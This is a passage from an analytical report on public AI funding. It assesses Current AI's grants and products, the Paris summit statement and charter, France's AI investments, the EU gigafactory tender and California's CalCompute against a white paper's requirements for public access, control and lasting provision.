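The grants total $3.2 million, or 0.8 per cent of the announced $400 million. Current AI has also spent money on staff and products, but even allowing for those, the sum is small for an organisation that had existed for well over a year. Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm."

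This is a reasonable answer for the grants themselves. The average grant of $800,000 could pay for language data that no company would find worth collecting. The answer is less convincing for a public option, which affects prices and quality only if many people use it. Current AI has also made little visible progress towards its fundraising target of $2.5 billion by February 2030. It put its backing at over $400 million in July 2025, and The Next Web still reported commitments just above $400 million a year later. To reach the target, Current AI would have to raise nearly $600 million a year from then on.

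The wording of the target has also changed. In the 2025 release, Current AI aimed to "raise" $2.5 billion, but by 2026 The Next Web wrote that it aimed to "mobilise" that amount. Funders often use "mobilise" to include money that others spend alongside their own, so the newer target may be easier to meet.

### A pocket device and a chatbot

Current AI's products have been more visible than its grants. With Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, it developed Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Others can build on its open-source design. The device could serve people without internet access, but The Next Web's report on the project does not give the number of devices made or users reached.

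In July 2026, Current AI launched Alpha Chat in Geneva, a prototype chatbot built on the Swiss model Apertus. Ten organisations built it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as the model, safety tools or computing power. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation compared open models on their openness, governance, language coverage and the origins of their data.

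Unlike most commercial chatbots, Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have spent and which tools the system uses during a conversation, and they can delete all their data with one click. These choices fit the white paper's argument that public AI could develop in directions that private firms neglect.

Alpha Chat, though, added little at first as a way of reaching the public, because the Public AI Inference Utility had offered a free chat service on Apertus since September 2025. It presumably also shares the weaknesses that users had found in Apertus. Alpha Chat is the first milestone of AI Potluck, a twelve-month project to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. A prototype from the project's early weeks tests whether the organisations can work together, but not whether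 they can run a dependable service for millions of people.

Current AI also made an agreement with Sakana AI, a Japanese company, to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in the Global South that the big models don't serve. Sakana AI was one of Current AI's supporters at the launch, and its chief operating officer was one of the champions. The Next Web does not report the agreement's value or who pays. These details matter more than they would with an unconnected company, because a funding partnership that does business with its backers needs clear conflict-of-interest rules.

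### Links with the Public AI Network

Current AI and the Public AI Network now describe their aims in similar words. Bdeir calls for a "public alternative" that is free to anyone, like the World Wide Web, and EPFL describes Current AI as building "a public option for AI". The slogan on the home page of AI Potluck, the chatbot project, is *AI built and owned by the public*, which could be mistaken for the network's own. But the February 2025 release used the term "public interest AI", the name of the summit theme, and not "public option" or "public AI".

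The newer vocabulary could have come from several places. Mozilla had its own "Public AI" strategy, which Tech Brew (2024) described four months before the summit. The strategy aimed to give nonprofits, governments and socially minded companies more access to AI, as a complement to the commercial market. Bdeir led Mozilla's AI strategy before becoming Current AI's chief executive, so the vocabulary may have come from Mozilla rather than from the network's white paper.

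Mozilla connects the two organisations in other ways. It helps fund the Public AI Inference Utility and contributed to Alpha Chat. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has also backed both organisations, first supporting the network's organising and later becoming a core partner of Current AI. Its shared backing is weak evidence of a connection, since it gave $73.5 million in grants across a wide range of causes in 2024 alone.

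Evidence of direct cooperation is thinner. The launch list does not include the Public AI Network, Metagov or Aspen Digital. The first grants went to organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and Brazil, so Metagov, a US nonprofit, does not seem to have received one. The Next Web names three of the ten organisations behind Alpha Chat (Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab), and EPFL describes the role of the Apertus developers. Neither mentions the network or its utility, but most of the contributors are unnamed, so the network may have had a smaller role. The network and Current AI draw on the same funders, people and models. None of this shows that the network's campaign led France or anyone else to fund Current AI.

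### Current AI against the three requirements

Public access is the white paper's requirement that Current AI comes closest to meeting. Its two main products are open source, and it funds work in languages that the market serves badly. But by mid-2026 it had produced only a prototype and a device of unknown reach, while the white paper requires a service that everyone can actually use.

Current AI's record on public control is weaker. "Accountability" is one of its three areas of work, but the term refers to auditing and public engagement for AI systems in general, not to Current AI's own governance. Only one of the seven core partners is a government. Four are philanthropic organisations and two are companies, and the board's chair leads one of the philanthropic funders. The launch release does not explain how the partners share decisions or how citizens could overrule them. In the interview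 that Graham published, Bdeir said that Current AI is building AI "not governed by any one country or any one company". That protects it from capture by a single backer, but the white paper also requires binding public oversight of the important decisions. Current AI would also not meet the stricter definition of Vincent and colleagues, who wanted public bodies to fund, provide and govern public AI.

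The white paper allows private money if some mechanism stops the funder from enclosing the result or blocking public accountability, so funding from Google and Salesforce does not by itself disqualify Current AI. Open-source licences largely prevent enclosure, because a company cannot take back code that everyone already has the right to copy. Bdeir also stressed that the backers expect no return, telling TechCrunch, "They're not investors, they're funders."

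A funder that wants no return can still have an interest in what a project does. Google sells AI models, and a successful public option would compete with them. Google could discourage that competition without a formal veto by declining to give again, and Current AI needs its backers to give again to get anywhere near $2.5 billion. With seven core partners, no single company is likely to dictate terms. But the white paper recommends a rule to prevent this, such as one giving a deliberative body the final say, and the launch documents do not contain one.

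Lasting provision is the requirement furthest from being met. Kahn called the $400 million an "endowment", which normally means capital that an institution invests while spending only the income. If Current AI invested the money this way and spent 4 per cent a year, it would have $16 million annually for as long as the capital lasted. That is about eight times the yearly cost of the computing that donors gave the Public AI Inference Utility in September 2025, so it could fund a modest public service indefinitely. But the press release describes an "initial" investment and a five-year fundraising target, and contains no commitment to keep any service running after that.

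## What governments committed at the summit and what followed

Current AI was one of several initiatives that governments announced around the Paris summit, and it was far from the largest. Some of the others were declarations that committed no money. Political leaders announced the largest sums, but private companies were to invest them. Most of the public money that governments offered depended on later budgets or on finding private partners.

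### The summit statement

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the statement that closed the summit on 11 February 2025. France, India and China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported.

The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, announces that founding members "have launched a major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". The platform, presumably Current AI although the statement does not name it, would support digital public goods and projects in data, model development, auditing, computing power and financing. The signatories also listed "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities and favoured open AI models, within each country's own rules.

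The statement specifies no funding or deadline and does not require any government to act on public AI. Its closest thing to an obligation is a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact. The American and British refusals to sign therefore cost the public AI campaign no money, but they showed that two of the governments best able to fund it would not endorse even a general statement.

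### The Paris Charter

On the same day, ten governments endorsed a longer text, *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025): Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* gives the same list. Euronews counted eleven governments behind Current AI, including Slovakia, which it probably confused with Slovenia.

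The charter is the closest any governments came in Paris to adopting the Public AI Network's argument. It links the benefits of AI to "building open public goods and infrastructure, providing an alternative to existing market concentration", and to democratic participation. It also notes that openness in AI currently depends on a few firms choosing to release parts of their models. But the charter takes Tisné's position on computing power rather than the network's, treating good data as the main bottleneck and recommending smaller models for local needs.

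The governments promised to uphold the charter's values and support a global initiative for AI in the public interest. They also promised to identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives "in select areas of collaboration by 30 June 2025". This is the charter's only deadline, and a government could meet it by describing a contribution without paying for one. The charter sets no minimum sum and appoints nobody to check compliance. No joint list of contributions seems to have appeared by 30 June. The nearest visible result was Morocco's closer partnership with Current AI, announced two days later.

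The charter promises that civil society and affected communities will take part in deliberation about the initiative and that participation will shape its governance. It does not say who will choose the participants or whether the initiative's funders must follow their advice. This falls short of the binding oversight that the network's white paper requires.

### France's €109 billion

Just before the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, the largest French figure. He called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion private investment project in the United States that President Trump had announced a few weeks earlier.

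The comparison was apt, because the investment was not French public spending either. Euronews reported that the United Arab Emirates would provide €30–50 billion for a data centre campus and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield €20 billion. Together, these pledges make up 46 to 64 per cent of the total. French companies, including the telecoms groups Iliad and Orange and the defence group Thales, were also to contribute.

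The investors will generally own what they build. A partial exception is Campus IA, a planned data centre at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with an eventual capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. According to Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026), its partners are the Emirati fund MGX, the French AI company Mistral, the American chipmaker Nvidia and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. The French state therefore has an indirect stake in what seems to be the campus the Emirates promised. The stake may bring the state a return and some influence over the company, but it does not entitle universities or citizens to use the computers.

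The state contributes to the package mainly by helping developers build. When it met the data centre industry in January 2026, the French ministry responsible for AI listed available land, simpler procedures and support for developers, and said that projects were gradually taking shape (Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, 2026). It is unclear how much of the €109 billion investors have spent, but they have kept making promises. ActuIA reported that in June 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank confirmed a plan to invest up to €75 billion in French data centres.

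France's reported €100 million for Current AI is about 0.1 per cent of €109 billion. That gives a fair idea of the two projects' relative scale but is a poor measure of the government's priorities. The €100 million is public money given without expecting a return, while the €109 billion is mostly private capital that investors hope to profit from and that Macron could not have redirected to a nonprofit. Much of the larger sum will also go on buildings and chips, which cost far more than the datasets and tools that Current AI funds.

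France's own AI budget is a better basis for comparison. A Sénat report puts the cost of the national AI strategy at €2.4 billion, and a question in an Assemblée nationale committee cited a similar figure of €2.5 billion in public money since 2018. Current AI's share would be about 4 per cent of either figure, which is modest but forty times the percentage that the comparison with €109 billion suggests.

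### InvestAI and the gigafactories

At the summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. A group of companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst had already promised €150 billion of this over five years, and von der Leyen offered to add €50 billion. In return, the companies wanted a "drastically simplified" set of AI rules, which they planned to work on with the Commission.

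The part of InvestAI closest to public infrastructure is a set of AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. The Commission first planned to put €20 billion into them. Sedlák noted in *Sliby vs. realita* that the public contribution had halved to €10 billion by the time the Commission invited bids on 30 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, described a plan for up to seven sites, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, that together would more than double the EU's computing power for AI. Private investors were to supply the remaining €20 billion of the €30 billion total.

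Even the €10 billion is mostly conditional, although Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) presented it as money on offer. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for the years after 2027, and the states would again have to match it. The firm public commitment is thus about €2 billion, or 7 per cent of the €30 billion total. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reported that France planned to contribute €100 million, the same amount as its reported contribution to Current AI.

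According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), EU law allowed governments either to help pay for the computers or to promise to buy time on them. The Commission chose the second option, so public money will not pay for construction directly. A consortium raises the money, builds the site and runs it. Once the site is operating, the EU buys computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states buy at least as much. The consortium can use these guaranteed sales to reassure its lenders.

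In Lichfield's railway analogy, private companies would own most of the track and governments would buy tickets in advance. This protects taxpayers from some construction risks, because they pay only for a service that exists. But it leaves them without the asset when the contract ends, and the network called for permanent public provision in its white paper. Public bodies can share ownership by joining a consortium. Spain's bid combines the national and Catalan governments with Banco Santander, Telefónica and other companies.

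Open Future's main objection is that the project may rely on large foreign cloud companies as customers. Bidders must show that someone will buy the capacity that governments do not, and the rules allow these companies to be the buyers. They could keep control of the services they run at the sites, outside some of the sovereignty conditions that otherwise apply. A project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology companies might therefore need their business to stay solvent. Open Future also questions whether European researchers, firms and public bodies will want computing on this scale. Building the sites first may push them towards large models, whereas the Paris Charter favoured smaller ones.

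The governments' share of the computing time could still be valuable to the public AI movement. One per cent of a single gigafactory would be 1,000 chips, about six times the capacity that donors set aside for the Public AI Inference Utility in September 2025. The intended users include universities, small firms and public administrations. But governments would have to reserve some of their time for a service open to the general public, and the published plans include no commitment to do so.

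None of the gigafactories existed by December 2026. The Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then extended the deadline again. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) gives 30 December for the category in which Spain is competing, with awards in early 2027 and construction starting later that year. Sedlák gives 4 February 2027, perhaps for the other category. The absence of bids before a deadline is only weak evidence that interest is lacking, since bidders often submit at the last moment. Spain and the Czech company České Radiokomunikace both still wanted to compete, although the company's project manager complained that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional.

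### Two later programmes

California's CalCompute comes closer to the network's idea of public computing power than the gigafactories do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law in September 2025 as part of Senate Bill 53, which mainly concerns the safety of the most advanced AI models. The law provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public cloud computing cluster. State officials and legislative leaders appoint the members from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and technical experts. The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", if possible within the University of California.

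CalCompute is meant to widen access to computing and support research that benefits the public. The consortium must recommend which users and projects qualify, how to govern the cluster and what it would cost, in a plan due by 1 January 2027. The law gives CalCompute a stronger legal basis for public ownership than anything governments announced in Paris, but it provides no money, and the CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature funds it. If the University of California hosts the cluster, the university may also accept private donations for it.

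State senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in an earlier AI safety bill in February 2024, six months before the network's white paper and a year before the Paris summit, so neither can have inspired the original proposal. Newsom vetoed that bill, and Wiener brought the idea back in the new one. The network existed by then, but nothing in the law connects CalCompute to it.

France's later programme is funded but has fewer public conditions. On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced an additional €655 million of public investment in AI through France 2030, the state's innovation programme. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) reported that the money would support infrastructure, computing power, research, businesses and industrial sectors. The government controls the programme, but the announcement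 did not specify who would own what the money paid for or whether outside researchers and citizens could use it.

Lecornu's reason was national independence. A week earlier, the US government had cut off non-American users' access to Anthropic's Fable model over security concerns, and Lecornu argued that France could not depend on partners able to do this. The network's white paper had warned about relying on suppliers who could withdraw a service, but the warning was about companies, not governments. Relying on a French company could resolve Lecornu's concern without giving the public any control.

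The government's chatbot, the Assistant, for example, runs on models from Mistral, a private company, whereas the canton of Ticino had chosen the publicly built Apertus for its translations. The government planned to extend the Assistant from 10,000 civil servants to one million, at a cost of about €700,000, or 70 cents per person. The public cannot use it but may benefit if it speeds up official procedures. Lecornu did not present either the chatbot or the €655 million as a result of the Paris summit, and neither has an evident link to the coalition.

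### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Amount | Source of money | Owner | Public access | Public control | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit statement | None | None | None | General aim | None created | Signed, with no funding duties |
| Paris Charter | None | Contributions to be identified | None | General aim | Participation promised, no mechanism | Deadline passed, no joint list evident |
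| Current AI | $400 million announced | Foundations, companies and France | Nonprofit | Open-source products | Limited | First grants of $3.2 million |
| French investment package | €109 billion | Mostly private and Emirati investors | Mostly the investors | None guaranteed | Ordinary regulation; public bank in one project | Some projects advancing |
| InvestAI as a whole | €200 billion | €150 billion from companies, €50 billion top-up | Varies by project | Varies by project | Varies by project | Total spending unclear |
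| Gigafactories, part of InvestAI | €30 billion | Up to €10 billion public, the rest private | Consortia, mainly private | Share of computing time for public buyers | Through purchase contracts | Bidding open, no awards |
| CalCompute | None in the law | State budget or donations | Public, preferably a university | To be decided | Publicly appointed consortium designs it | Plan due 1 January 2027 |
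| French programme of June 2026 | €655 million | French state | Not specified | Not specified | Government | Announced |

No row in the table combines public money, public ownership and guaranteed public access. CalCompute comes closest on ownership, but the law gives it no budget. Larger commitments are not necessarily more binding. The gigafactories are backed by an EU regulation and a formal tender, while the far larger French package depends on the plans of individual investors, who can change them.

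### Milestone or arms race

Mozilla called the summit a milestone for open and public AI. In its view, governments had treated open-source AI mainly as a risk at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, but in Paris many saw openness as part of making AI safe and useful. The official texts support this view, since the summit statement favours open models and ten governments endorsed an alternative to concentrated markets. ROOST, a nonprofit that provides free, open-source tools for online safety, also launched in Paris, with backing from the founders of Discord, OpenAI and Roblox.

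The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued that an arms race between firms and states was eclipsing the public interest. The funding announcements support this reading. Macron compared the French package to Stargate, and most of the €200 billion that von der Leyen announced consisted of companies' own investment plans. In 2026 Lecornu justified new public spending as a way to avoid dependence on the United States, and public access was at most a secondary concern.

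Mozilla was right about the change in official language, but open models do not require the public funding or control that the network wants. A government can praise them and leave companies to decide which ones to release. AI Now described the balance of spending better, though private investment did not simply displace public AI. Emirati and Canadian investors would have been unlikely to fund a free public service if Macron had turned them away. Governments had more choice over the resources they controlled, such as land, planning procedures and their own purchases. France used land and planning procedures to attract private data centres, and chose a private company's models for its civil servants.
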